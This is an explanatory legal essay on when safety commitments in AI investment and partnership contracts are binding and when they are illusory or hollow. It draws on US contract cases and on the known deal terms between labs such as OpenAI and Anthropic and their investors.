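# Safety commitments in AI investment contracts: when they are enforceable and when they are illusory

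## Safety clauses in AI deals and the questions that test them

A safety clause is a term in an investment or partnership contract meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Such clauses exist because the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called labs, need far more money than their founders or donors can give, and some began with a public mission they did not want investors to override. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. When labs like these raise money, the two sides sometimes write the mission into the deal through caps on investors' profits, non-voting shares, an outside ethics board, or terms that change once the lab reaches artificial general intelligence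 (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Whether such a term can bind a company that later wants to change course depends partly on contract law, and partly on who has the power to insist on the term and who would want to.

### The documents

An investor in a private company signs several documents, and whom a clause binds and who can change it depend on which document contains it. The share purchase agreement sets the price, what each side states about itself, and what has to happen before the money moves. The investors' rights agreement governs the years after the sale. The opening note to the model *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), published by the National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body, lists the usual subjects: the investor's rights to receive information, have its shares registered for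 public sale, and buy into later rounds, and "post-closing covenants", which are promises the company must keep after it has the money. A lab that promised an investor to run certain tests before each release would most naturally put the promise in the investors' rights agreement.

A company files its charter with the state, and the charter binds every shareholder, including people who buy in years later. Anthropic's public benefit purpose is in its charter, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its stock market listing. A limited liability company (LLC) instead has an operating agreement, a contract among its owners, who can shape it much more freely than shareholders can shape a charter. OpenAI has used this form too, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI Global, LLC. The federal court in *Musk v. Altman*, a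 suit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, its co-founder and early donor, described this history in its *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, January 2026).

The parties usually exchange technology and computing power under separate license and cloud agreements. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it also signed a joint development agreement to build OpenAI a supercomputer, act as its only cloud supplier, and hold an exclusive license to sell one OpenAI model for a year. A restriction on what an investor may do with a model belongs in this type of contract. A side letter gives one investor terms that the others do not get. A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend, often without binding them. Microsoft and OpenAI signed a nonbinding one in September 2025 on turning Microsoft's investments into shares of a new public benefit corporation.

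The contracts in an AI deal can depend on one another. On February 27, 2026, Amazon and OpenAI signed a letter about a further investment of nearly $35 billion, which Amazon then filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter prevails over the share purchase agreement wherever the two conflict. Amazon's duty to pay also ends if either side validly terminates a collaboration agreement that Amazon's cloud business signed with OpenAI the same day. To assess a safety promise in the purchase agreement, a reader would therefore need to read at least the letter and the collaboration agreement as well.

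### A few terms of contract law

The same letter contains examples of most of the basic terms. A promise is a commitment to act, or not to act, in the future. Amazon's subsidiary promises to buy 50,895,254 preferred shares, and OpenAI promises to sell them. A condition is an event that must occur before a party has to perform a duty. For example, Amazon need not buy if OpenAI has signed an agreement to sell itself to someone else. When a condition fails, the buyer keeps its money and nobody has broken a promise. A representation is a statement of fact that the other side may rely on, such as each party's statement that it has authority to sign.

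Consideration is what each side gives or promises in exchange, here cash for shares, and US courts will not enforce most promises without it. A breach is a failure to perform a promise when performance is due. A remedy is what a court grants for a breach, either money or an order to perform. Amazon and OpenAI agreed that either may seek such an order. They also capped payments under the letter at the unpaid part of the $35 billion, except in cases of fraud or willful misconduct.

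An investor who holds only a promise of safe conduct has to go to court after a breach, while one whose next payment is conditional on that conduct can decline to pay. One condition in the Amazon letter is that OpenAI has kept, in all material respects, its promises to Amazon in a companion investment letter, and OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief must certify this. If the companion letter included a promise of caution, a material breach of it would therefore let Amazon withhold up to $35 billion, though Amazon may waive the condition whenever it likes.

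### Who promises what to whom

In a safety clause, either the lab promises an investor that it will be cautious, or the investor accepts a limit on something it would normally get for its money.

Limits on investors seem to be the better documented kind. Some cap returns, as with Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits. Others restrict votes. Anthropic's preliminary filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), but both hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. Others restrict access to the technology or control over it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee the lab's work on AGI, according to the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, writing in March 2024. US national-security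 review of foreign investment has long required wording that limits access, so drafters can reuse it. The NVCA form has an optional definition that covers access to non-public technical information, board and observer seats, and involvement in decisions about the use, development or release of critical technology.

The direction of the promise matters because it determines who has a reason to enforce it. Suppose a lab promises an investor six weeks of outside testing before each release, then skips the tests and beats a rival to market. The lab has broken its promise, but the investor's shares have gone up. Courts measure damages by the loss to the person who received the promise, so this investor has no loss to claim and little reason to sue. The people an untested model might hurt are not parties to the contract, and a contract can bar outsiders from enforcing it. Amazon and OpenAI, for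 instance, agreed that only they and their successors may enforce any part of their letter.

Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 contained a target return of $92 billion on its early investments in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That was roughly seven times the $13 billion or so Microsoft had put in. Tallarita argues that investors at this scale will ask for control rights, meaning rights to make or block decisions, and will use them to push a board toward profit. His example is November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not sustain the dismissal against investors including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital. He attributes the dismissal to safety concerns, but this is disputable because the board's stated reason, in an announcement that is now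 a trial exhibit, was that Altman had not been consistently candid. The episode is therefore better evidence of investors' power over a board than of their effect on safety.

Some investors have reasons to want a safety clause. A disaster, or a ban that followed one, could wipe out an investor's stake, and a cloud company that resells the lab's models also has its reputation to protect. The cloud company may also compete with the lab, in which case it might welcome any clause that slows the lab down. A lab that anticipates this will be reluctant to agree to the clause.

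Limits on investors create the opposite incentive, because the lab benefits from them and so has a reason to defend them. Some limits don't need defending. For example, a holder of nonvoting shares has no vote to cast. But the lab can bargain a limit away when it next needs money, as OpenAI did with its profit cap.

### Illusory promises and hollow clauses

An illusory promise is worded as a promise but leaves the speaker free to perform or not, so it is not legally a promise. "The lab will take such safety measures as it sees fit" is an example. OpenAI's founding commitment to work for the public benefit "when applicable" comes close. Tallarita calls it "flexible at best" and points out that the board decides when it applies.

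A hollow clause is legally valid but changes nobody's conduct, because of its wording, who makes decisions under it, the remedy for breach, or the ways it lets a party out. The promise of six weeks' testing was hollow because the lab lost nothing by breaking it, even though the promise was definite, the investor had paid for it, and the breach was plain.

Safety clauses in AI deals are probably hollow more often than they are legally invalid. Large investment contracts rarely fail for lack of consideration, because the investor pays money in return for shares, and that single exchange can support every promise in the document. The parties also have expensive lawyers who can draft a binding obligation when their clients want one. This is an inference from how such deals work, and too few of the contracts are public to check it by counting. If it is right, the legal validity of a safety clause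 is very weak evidence that the clause has any practical effect.

### Where the known terms come from

Most of the contract text is private, and the part that has come out did so mainly through securities filings and one lawsuit.

Anthropic had to publish many documents to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 exhibits with the October filing, including charter documents, an investors' rights agreement, five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and the agreements that govern its trust and its founders' shares. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced. OpenAI has disclosed less. It said publicly in June 2026 that it had filed for a listing, but it filed confidentially, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC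 paperwork for IPO*.

Even the published contracts are incomplete. SEC rules let a company omit terms that it treats as private and regards as not material, and companies use the rule freely. Anthropic withheld the revenue targets on which part of Google's funding depends. In its letter with OpenAI, Amazon blacked out the definitions of "Mandatory Funding Event", "Specified Event" and "Material Breach". Readers can therefore see that some event obliges Amazon to buy all its remaining shares, but not what that event is. Nothing in the visible text concerns AI safety, though the blacked-out definitions might.

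*Musk v. Altman* made older contracts public. The trial exhibits included the 36-page agreement of 2019 between Microsoft and OpenAI, with its definition of AGI, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models, holds transcripts of many other exhibits. However, litigants choose exhibits to help them win, and GeekWire described one batch of Musk's filings as a partial record selected to support his claims. The court's own account is more reliable because the judge flagged which facts the parties disputed. Contract terms also become public by chance. The New York Times learned from court documents in a Google antitrust case that Google could own at most 15% of Anthropic, without voting rights. The technology writer M.G. Siegler noted that the official versions were redacted and that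 Anthropic's lawyers had sent the unredacted one.

The terms of AI deals go out of date. Microsoft and OpenAI revised theirs again in April 2026, as Dellinger (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*, so the 2019 text is evidence only of what the two companies agreed then. A company's description of a contract is also weaker evidence than the contract itself. OpenAI told the public in 2019 that its new for-profit arm would put the mission ahead of investors' returns, but that statement doesn't establish whether any signed document obliged anyone to do so.

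### Seven questions

Seven questions test whether a safety clause can be binding. Their order matters somewhat, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. Is there a promise? Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. At trial he acknowledged that no contract governed the donation and said that he had relied on his understanding of the mission and on the corporate charter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026).

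2. Who judges compliance? Anthropic has pledged to pursue humanity's long-term benefit, but experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is doing so.

3. What triggers the clause? If OpenAI gives notice that it plans to list its shares, Amazon must buy the rest of its commitment four weeks later, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later. Both dates are easy to prove. The arrival of AGI has no such date.

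4. Who decides the cases that the contract does not foresee? No contract can specify which chief executive to hire or when to fire one, as Tallarita observes, so someone must hold that power. At Anthropic it lies with a board whose majority a trust generally elects, and the company intends the trustees to have no financial stake.

5. Who can detect a breach and sue, and by when? Musk had the means and the will to sue OpenAI, and the judge had accepted that a donor could bring such a claim. He still lost in May 2026, because the jury found that he had filed too late.

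6. What does a breach cost? Broadcom accepts notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips. According to Rijo, the notes carry 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period", which comes to an extra $40 million a year on each $1 billion. Few safety clauses have a price that anyone could work out in this way.

7. How easily can someone remove the clause? Anthropic's trust looks well protected from outside investors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and the employees, acting together, can overrule it.

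## Is there a binding promise at all?

Before a court can enforce a safety clause, it has to find a promise in the words. US judges often start from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. It isn't law, but courts rely on it heavily. Section 2 defines a promise as a show of intention to act, or not to act, in a specified way, made so that the other person has good reason to see it as a commitment. The comments exclude illusory promises, and someone who makes one also gives no consideration for the other side's promise.

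Under Section 77, a promise that lets the promisor choose between alternatives counts as consideration if each alternative would have counted on its own. It also counts if only one alternative would have, provided there is a substantial possibility that events will eliminate the others before the promisor chooses.

Suppose a lab promises an investor that before each release it will either pay for outside tests or wait thirty days. This is a real promise because both options burden the lab. If the choice is between paying for tests and carrying on as usual, the lab has promised nothing. Now suppose the lab may either pay for tests or rely on an evaluation that the government has published. Relying on a published evaluation doesn't burden the lab, but the government might stop publishing them, and then the lab would have to pay for tests. If both sides see that as a real possibility, the lab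 has made a real promise.

A lab can pass this test with a promise that requires very little of it. According to *Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, a chapter of an older contracts treatise, a promise is illusory only if the promisor's option is unlimited, but damages for breaking a promise to do one of several things depend on the least valuable of them. A promise to "commission outside tests or publish a paragraph explaining why not" is therefore a real promise, but an investor could claim no more for its breach than the value of the paragraph.

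### How much commitment the courts require

New York's highest court decided the strictest of the standard cases, *Strong v. Sheffield*, in 1895. According to Quimbee's case summary, Benjamin Strong had sold a business on credit to Louisa Sheffield's husband. The husband signed a note payable on demand, and she endorsed it, which made her answerable for the debt. In return, Strong said, "I will hold it until such time as I want my money", and he waited about two years. Chief Judge Andrews found that she had received no consideration, because Strong could have sued as soon as he had the note without breaking his word. His wait made no difference because the court had to look at what he had agreed to do.

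On this reasoning, a lab's good record under an optional clause doesn't make the clause binding. If the clause lets the lab stop testing whenever it likes, the lab can test every model for two years and still stop in the third. Strong lost because he spelled out that the length of the wait was up to him. If he had agreed to wait without naming a period, the court would have implied a reasonable one. A safety clause that is silent on timing may therefore bind a lab more tightly than one that expressly leaves the timing to the lab.

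Judges don't always read such wording literally. In *Smithers v. Junker* (1889), a debtor had signed a note payable at his convenience, with himself as "sole judge" of when that was. Judge Gresham ruled that the debtor could decide what time was reasonable but could not put off payment forever. The case probably differs from Strong's because this debtor had already received value and plainly owed the debt, so the only open question was when he would pay.

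Cardozo (1917), in *Wood v. Duff-Gordon*, went further and supplied a promise that nobody had written down. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon, a fashion designer, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to place her endorsements and sell her designs for at least a year, in exchange for half the profits. She then endorsed products without him and kept the money. When he sued, she argued that he had never promised to do anything. The New York court, by four votes to three, found that he had implicitly promised to use reasonable efforts, because her only pay was a share of the profits and she could not use anyone else in the meantime, so she would get nothing if he made no effort.

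This argument is much weaker for safety commitments. An investor gets its shares whether or not the lab tests its models, so the deal makes commercial sense without any duty to test, and a court would have little reason to imply one. A funder who paid a lab solely to develop a safety test, and received only the results in return, would have a better case for an implied duty.

Other promises depend on the opinion of the person making them. Peter Mattei, a California developer planning a shopping center, agreed to buy the neighboring land from Amelia Hopper. He had 120 days to complete the purchase, subject to an agent obtaining "leases satisfactory to the purchaser". Hopper backed out during that period. She argued that Mattei had committed to nothing, because he could always call the leases unsatisfactory. The California Supreme Court disagreed in *Mattei v. Hopper* (Spence, 1958). Mattei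 could refuse only if he was honestly dissatisfied with the leases, and this duty of good faith was enough to make his promise real. For matters such as mechanical fitness, courts ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied, but judging leases involves too many considerations for that test, so the court required only honesty.

A lab that promises to release a model "only if satisfied that it is safe" has therefore probably made a binding promise, at least in California, because it must not release a model it honestly believes is unsafe. How much this restrains a company that judges its own models is a separate question. A promise to take "such safety measures as it sees fit" lets the lab do as little as it likes. The two phrases are similar enough that a drafter could easily substitute one for the other by mistake.

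A right to cancel can also make a promise illusory. In *Miami Coca-Cola Bottling Co. v. Orange Crush Co.* (1924), Orange Crush had licensed a Miami bottler to make and sell its drink in perpetuity, and the bottler could cancel at any time, according to Quimbee. Orange Crush withdrew after about a year. A federal appeals court allowed this because the bottler had not bound itself to anything. Orange Crush might owe damages for the period in which both had performed, but not for the future.

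Fifty years later Amoco made the same argument against Laclede Gas. Amoco supplied propane to housing developments in Missouri under a contract that only Laclede had a right to cancel. In 1973, after a dispute over a price rise of three cents a gallon, Amoco declared the contract over because it lacked "mutuality". Ross (1975), in *Laclede Gas Company v. Amoco Oil Company*, held that the contract bound Amoco. Laclede could cancel only on an anniversary of the first delivery, and had to give 30 days' written notice. A right to cancel makes a promise illusory only if it is unrestricted, so even slight restrictions like these are enough to make the promise valid. A lab that could drop a testing clause on 30 days' notice would therefore have made a valid promise, but that promise would guarantee only about 30 days of testing.

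In all five of these leading cases, the party who attacked the other side's promise wanted to escape their own. Sheffield and Orange Crush succeeded, but neither ruling required Strong to wait or the bottler to produce anything. An investor who showed that a lab's safety promise was illusory would likewise gain, at best, an argument for not paying.

### An empty sentence in a valid deal

Even that argument usually fails in an investment contract, because the lab has given the investor shares. The first *Restatement*, of 1932, contained the rule that "one consideration may support a number of promises"; Murray's *American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law of Contracts Annotated* reproduces it among the section headings.

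That rule also keeps a contract valid when one of its sentences promises nothing. For example, an investor might agree to pay $500 million for a lab's shares, and the lab might add that it will take whatever safety measures it sees fit. The investor can't refuse to pay on the ground that the safety sentence is illusory, because it is getting the shares. It also can't sue if the lab takes no safety measures, because the sentence doesn't require any.

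The shares may also make a court less willing to treat the safety sentence as binding. Ross relied on a rule that if one reading of a contract would make it invalid and another would make it valid, judges prefer the valid one. He used this rule to find that Laclede had promised to buy all its propane for those developments from Amoco, though nobody had written that down. Because the investor receives shares, an AI investment contract is valid on either reading of its safety sentence, so the rule gives no reason to choose the stronger one. Judges' reluctance to treat any clause as meaningless might still help an investor, but they would have less reason to find a duty than Cardozo or Ross had.

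Consideration becomes a problem when the safety promise is in a separate document. If a lab signs a safety letter a year after the investor has paid, the payment can't be consideration for the letter, just as the husband's existing debt could not by itself support Louisa Sheffield's endorsement. New York has since relaxed the rule by statute for signed, written changes to a contract. Elsewhere, the simplest precaution is to sign the letter together with the next investment and make each conditional on the other.

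### Promises too vague to enforce

A lab may intend to bind itself and still fail because nobody can tell what it agreed to do. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* gives two reasons why courts refuse to enforce indefinite promises: the parties did not mean to bind themselves, or they left the court too little information to work out what they agreed to. Under section 33 of the second *Restatement*, terms are definite enough if they give a basis for deciding whether a breach has occurred and for choosing a remedy.

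The standard is not especially high. In the older treatise's example, a promise to convey ten acres out of a specified eighty, "averaging in value and quality with the whole", is definite enough even though nobody has marked out the ten. In the propane case the two companies disagreed about what "Wood River Area Posted Price" meant, and the contract had no fixed end date. The appeals court expected the trial judge to settle the price term, and it took the duration from testimony that natural gas would reach the last development in 10 to 15 years.

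Courts can fill gaps like these because they can consult something outside the contract, such as a price list or a construction schedule. They have nothing similar to consult for "appropriate safeguards." They might for "industry-standard testing" if the labs shared a standard, but AI testing changes so quickly that the parties could well disagree about what the standard was on the day of release. A contract avoids this problem if it names a test or a tester, or refers to a dated copy of a published policy.

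OpenAI made both a vague promise and a specific one in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set out the terms on which the state would not oppose the company's restructuring into a public benefit corporation. In one term, OpenAI agrees to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The term doesn't specify any measures, so almost any activity would comply. In another, OpenAI's nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission or control. A court could decide whether that promise had been kept by comparing the date of the notice with the date of the consent.

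### Recitals and statements of intent

The same memorandum opens with nine recitals, which are background statements that traditionally begin with "whereas". In one, OpenAI "is committed to creating jobs". The numbered terms follow the words "It is therefore agreed", and the first requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California. The state could point to a broken term if OpenAI moved its headquarters to Texas, subject to an exception for the boards' legal duties, but if OpenAI stopped creating jobs, the state would have only the recital, which contains no number or deadline.

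A recital of mission in an investment contract has the same weakness, but it can serve as evidence of what other terms mean. The opening recital in Wood's contract with Lady Duff-Gordon described his business organization as suited to placing her endorsements, and Cardozo inferred from this that Wood was supposed to use the organization. Similarly, suppose a lab owes a cloud company reasonable efforts to sell its models, and both have recited that safety may require delay. The lab could cite the recital if the cloud company complained about a late release. It would be much harder to establish a duty to delay from the recital alone.

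A recital that refers only to "the company's mission" may also lose its original meaning, because companies rewrite their missions. Fortune (2026) traced the changes in OpenAI's filings. In 2016 and 2017, the stated goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar quoted by Fortune, said that by 2026 neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentioned safety, and he expected this to make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. A drafter who wants a recital to keep its meaning should quote the mission's wording and date it.

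Statements of intent are weaker than recitals in one respect, since they are often not part of any contract. The court record in *Musk v. Altman* has several examples. In September 2017 Elon Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless its other founders made a firm commitment to stay. Sam Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that he would like to continue with it. Both men described their attitude to the structure without promising to keep it. Brockman seems to have understood the difference, because in November he wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added that if they became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie".

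His worry points to a separate legal risk, which is fraud. A person who states an intention he doesn't hold may be liable for fraud even without a contract, and in January 2026 the judge refused to reject Musk's fraud claims before trial. By then Musk had dropped his claim that the founders' dealings amounted to an implied contract. An investor who sued for fraud over a statement such as "we intend to test every model" would have to prove what the lab's leaders were thinking when they made it, and few leaders keep notes like Brockman's.

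### Nonbinding memoranda and the duty to negotiate

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their memorandum of understanding on September 11, 2025. OpenAI (2025) described the memorandum as "non-binding", said the companies were working on a definitive agreement, and closed with their "shared commitment to safety". That phrase comes from the announcement, not the memorandum, so it isn't evidence that the memorandum had a safety term. If the whole memorandum was nonbinding, even a detailed safety term would have created no duty to follow it.

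The commercial part of the plan soon became binding. OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, leaving Microsoft with roughly 27% of the new corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Parties to a nonbinding memorandum can put the terms they care about into contracts and drop the rest, so a safety term in such a memorandum is worth checking against the final agreement.

The title "memorandum of understanding" does not determine whether a document is binding. The California memorandum has that title, but its parties agreed to its terms, agreed that disputes would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and allowed termination only if both consent in writing. OpenAI also received the Attorney General's agreement not to object in return, on the condition that what it had told him was accurate.

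A nonbinding document can also acquire legal force from a binding one, as happened with a term sheet between two drug companies, SIGA Technologies and PharmAthene (Seitz, 2015, *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene*). In late 2005, SIGA was running out of money to develop a smallpox drug. The companies drew up a term sheet for a license, with "Non Binding Terms" in its footer. PharmAthene would pay a $6 million license fee, up to $10 million in milestone payments, and royalties of 8% to 12%. In March 2006, PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million. In the loan agreement, and again in a merger agreement that June, the companies promised to negotiate a license in good faith "in accordance with" the term sheet if the merger fell through.

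The drug then did well in trials, and SIGA won a $16.5 million government contract to develop it. SIGA ended the merger and demanded new terms that raised the upfront payment from $6 million to $100 million (Smith and Watson, 2013, *Agreements to Negotiate in Good Faith May Mean More Than You Think*). PharmAthene sued. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that an express promise to negotiate in good faith is enforceable, and in 2015 it upheld a $113 million award.

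Delaware lawyers distinguish two types of binding preliminary agreement, as Delaware Litigation's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Must Read Contract Decision* (2015) explains. In a Type I agreement, the parties have agreed on all essential terms and lack only the formal document. In a Type II agreement, such as SIGA's, they have left some essential terms open but promised to negotiate them in good faith.

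An investor could use a Type II agreement for safety. It might lend a lab money now under a contract in which both sides promise to negotiate a full testing agreement in line with an attached outline. The outline would name the tester and give it 30 days with each model before release. A lab that later offered only a page of principles would risk a finding of breach. The investor would still have to prove bad faith, which in Delaware means a conscious wrong with a dishonest purpose, not just bad judgment or negligence, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Enforcement of Agreement to Negotiate in Good Faith*. PharmAthene had internal emails showing that SIGA regretted the deal. It also had lost profits to claim, while an investor deprived of a testing agreement might have none. The investor's prospects are worse in some other jurisdictions. According to Morris James'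 *Supreme Court Upholds Expectation Damages Award For Breach of A Preliminary Agreement*, the dissent in the 2015 case pointed out that some jurisdictions award only the money that the injured party spent in reliance on the agreement.

In September 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they were "actively working to finalize contractual terms." The announcement described what the companies were doing. It was not a binding promise, because either could have stopped.

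### The notice to OpenAI's investors

OpenAI said in 2019 that all its investors and employees sign agreements that the company's obligation to its charter comes first, even at the expense of their financial stake, and that the paperwork opens with a big purple box. A later version of the box's text appears on the cover of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the operating agreement of a company through which employees appear to have held stakes in OpenAI. OpenAI Global, the company in which Microsoft invested, used nearly the same wording and advised investors to treat their investment as something like a donation.

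The notice begins with the company's purpose, to advance the mission of ensuring that safe AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity. It then ranks the company's duty to this mission and to the charter's principles above "any obligation to generate a profit". The third part is a disclaimer that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to make one. The last part permits the company to reinvest any or all of its cash flow in research and development without any obligation to the members.

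If OpenAI had held back a model for six months because of a safety concern and an investor had sued over the lost revenue, the notice would have been a strong defense, since the investor had agreed that the company owed it no profit. But if OpenAI had released the model early to beat a rival, the investor could not have used the disclaimer or the permission to object, because both only remove duties the company might otherwise have owed its investors. The permission even covers spending every dollar on making models more powerful, since that is also research and development.

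Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, read the operating agreement more generously, arguing that it created a contractual duty to advance the charitable mission above all else. The words "duty to this mission" support that reading, because a company can't rank a duty that doesn't exist. OpenAI also described advancing the charter's aims as the company's primary fiduciary obligation. But a duty to advance a mission this broad is very hard to turn into a duty to run a particular test or delay a particular model. OpenAI's leaders could have argued that releasing the model early advanced the mission, for instance by keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. So although the notice is good evidence that investors gave up a claim to profit, it does little to show that OpenAI owed anyone a specific precaution.

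The wording that California obtained in 2025 is stronger. The new corporation's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this the most important of the 20 concessions OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The requirement is a duty rather than a permission, and a director who voted against a safety measure to protect revenue would breach it. However, the directors still decide for themselves what the mission requires.

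## When one side judges its own compliance

Many safety clauses let a lab or an investor judge its own compliance, as directors do when they decide what a mission requires. The party that made the promise usually has the test results and the engineers and sets the release date, so the contract leaves it to decide whether it has done enough. The value of such a promise depends on the standard in the clause and how closely a court will review the decision.

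### From sole discretion to flat prohibition

Suppose an investor wants a lab to hold back dangerous models. The table lists five standards the lab's lawyers could offer, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | Example | What the investor would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sole discretion | The lab may delay a release in its sole discretion | Bad faith at least, and in some states even that may not be enough |
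| Honest judgment | The lab will not release a model unless it believes in good faith that the model is safe | The lab's leaders did not believe it |
| Reasonable judgment | The lab will not release a model unless it reasonably believes that the model is safe | A reasonable lab with the same evidence would not have believed it |
| Efforts | The lab will use commercially reasonable efforts to remove dangerous abilities before release | The lab did less than the contract's benchmark required |
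| Flat prohibition | The lab will not release a model that has failed a named test | The model failed, and the lab released it |

Under the honest-judgment standard in the California case *Mattei v. Hopper*, a lab whose leaders are sincerely overconfident after one afternoon of testing would not be in breach. It could be in breach under a reasonableness standard, but the investor would then need experts to testify about what a reasonable lab does, and the lab would hire experts who disagreed.

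Efforts clauses come in several grades, including "best efforts", "reasonable best efforts" and "commercially reasonable efforts". Courts give these labels less weight than do the many deal lawyers who rank them by strictness. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court read both "commercially reasonable" and "reasonable best" efforts as duties to take all reasonable steps. An investor who uses its bargaining power to get a lab to accept the next stricter grade may therefore gain little in Delaware.

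How the contract defines the required efforts matters more. Troutman Pepper's *Chancery Addresses “Commercially Reasonable Efforts” Clauses* (2024) distinguishes inward-facing clauses, which compare a company's efforts with its own usual practice, from outward-facing clauses, which compare them with what similar companies would do.

Efforts clauses require a party only to try, a limitation that their place in the table hides. A lab could work hard to remove a model's ability to help with bioweapons, fail, and release the model anyway without breaching the example clause in the table. A careful investor would also want a clause prohibiting release if those efforts fail.

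A flat prohibition leaves the least to judgment, but the parties can still dispute what its wording covers. If it prohibits "release", the lab may argue that a preview for 500 selected customers isn't a release.

### How far good faith limits discretion

US courts read a duty of good faith, known as the implied covenant, into contracts. This duty is the main legal limit on a party that judges its own performance. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court explained that courts use it to stop a party from exploiting its discretion in a way that defeats the purpose of the deal, and to fill gaps that the parties could not have anticipated.

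The court's example of the first use is *Blish v. Thompson Automatic Arms Corp.*, in which an underwriter could cancel a sale if market conditions made it inadvisable in the underwriter's "absolute judgment". The *Blish* court held that even absolute discretion came with an implied condition of "sincerity, honesty, fair dealing and good faith". So a Delaware lab with absolute discretion to decide whether a model is safe probably can't declare it safe while believing it isn't.

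California courts are less willing to limit a party's discretion when the contract grants it expressly. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a production company had transferred its rights in Tom Waits's early recordings to a company that became part of Warner. The contract allowed Warner to market the recordings or, at its election, to refrain. When another label asked to license some of the songs, Warner made its consent depend on Waits's, and Waits refused. The production company sued, arguing that Warner had to use its discretion in good faith. The California Court of Appeal ruled against the production company because a court may override an express grant of discretion only if the contract would otherwise be illusory. This contract wasn't illusory, since Warner had promised minimum payments.

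That reasoning works against investors in AI labs. The shares they receive already make the contract valid, as Warner's minimum payments did, so a California court would have no reason to limit the lab's discretion. An investor that wants honest judgment from a lab in California should write "honest judgment" into the clause and leave out "sole discretion".

Some courts examine how a party reached its decision even when they won't substitute their own. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), the testing company suspected that someone else had taken the SAT, a college admissions test, for a New York student whose score had risen by 410 points. Its contract let it cancel doubtful scores but also invited students to submit evidence. New York's highest court held that the company had to consider the student's evidence in good faith, but did not order it to release the score.

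English law has a similar rule from *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). BP had refused a death benefit to the widow of an engineer who vanished from a tanker, because in its opinion he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court set that opinion aside by three votes to two. A party whose contract lets it decide such a question must weigh the relevant matters, ignore irrelevant ones, and avoid a conclusion that no reasonable decision-maker could reach. A lab that declared a model safe without reading its own test report would likely break this rule, even if its leaders sincerely believed the declaration. If they had read the report and taken an optimistic view of it, the lab would probably have complied.

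The second use, filling gaps, is much narrower. Delaware courts will not use the implied covenant to add a protection that the parties could have written themselves. In *Nemec v. Shrader*, a stock plan let a company buy back retired executives' shares at book value "at any time". The company did so just before a sale that would have made the shares worth far more. The executives lost because they could have anticipated a later sale.

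*Glaxo v. DRIT* is closer to the risk in a safety clause. Glaxo owed royalties until the last valid claim of certain patents expired, and the contract defined valid claims to exclude any that had been disclaimed. Glaxo disclaimed a key patent and stopped paying. The Delaware Supreme Court found no gap in the contract to fill, since the definition already allowed for disclaimers. A lab that promised to test every "Covered Model" could avoid testing a model in much the same way, if the definition excluded models that the lab had reclassified as research prototypes.

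Definitions can also become outdated. In *Cincinnati SMSA v. Cincinnati Bell*, a partner had agreed not to compete in "Cellular Service", which the contract defined by reference to the federal licenses that then existed. Regulators later created a new class of license for a rival type of mobile phone service, and the court refused to extend the promise to it. Similarly, a testing clause limited to "large language models" could fail to cover a lab's new systems if the lab moved to a different kind of system.

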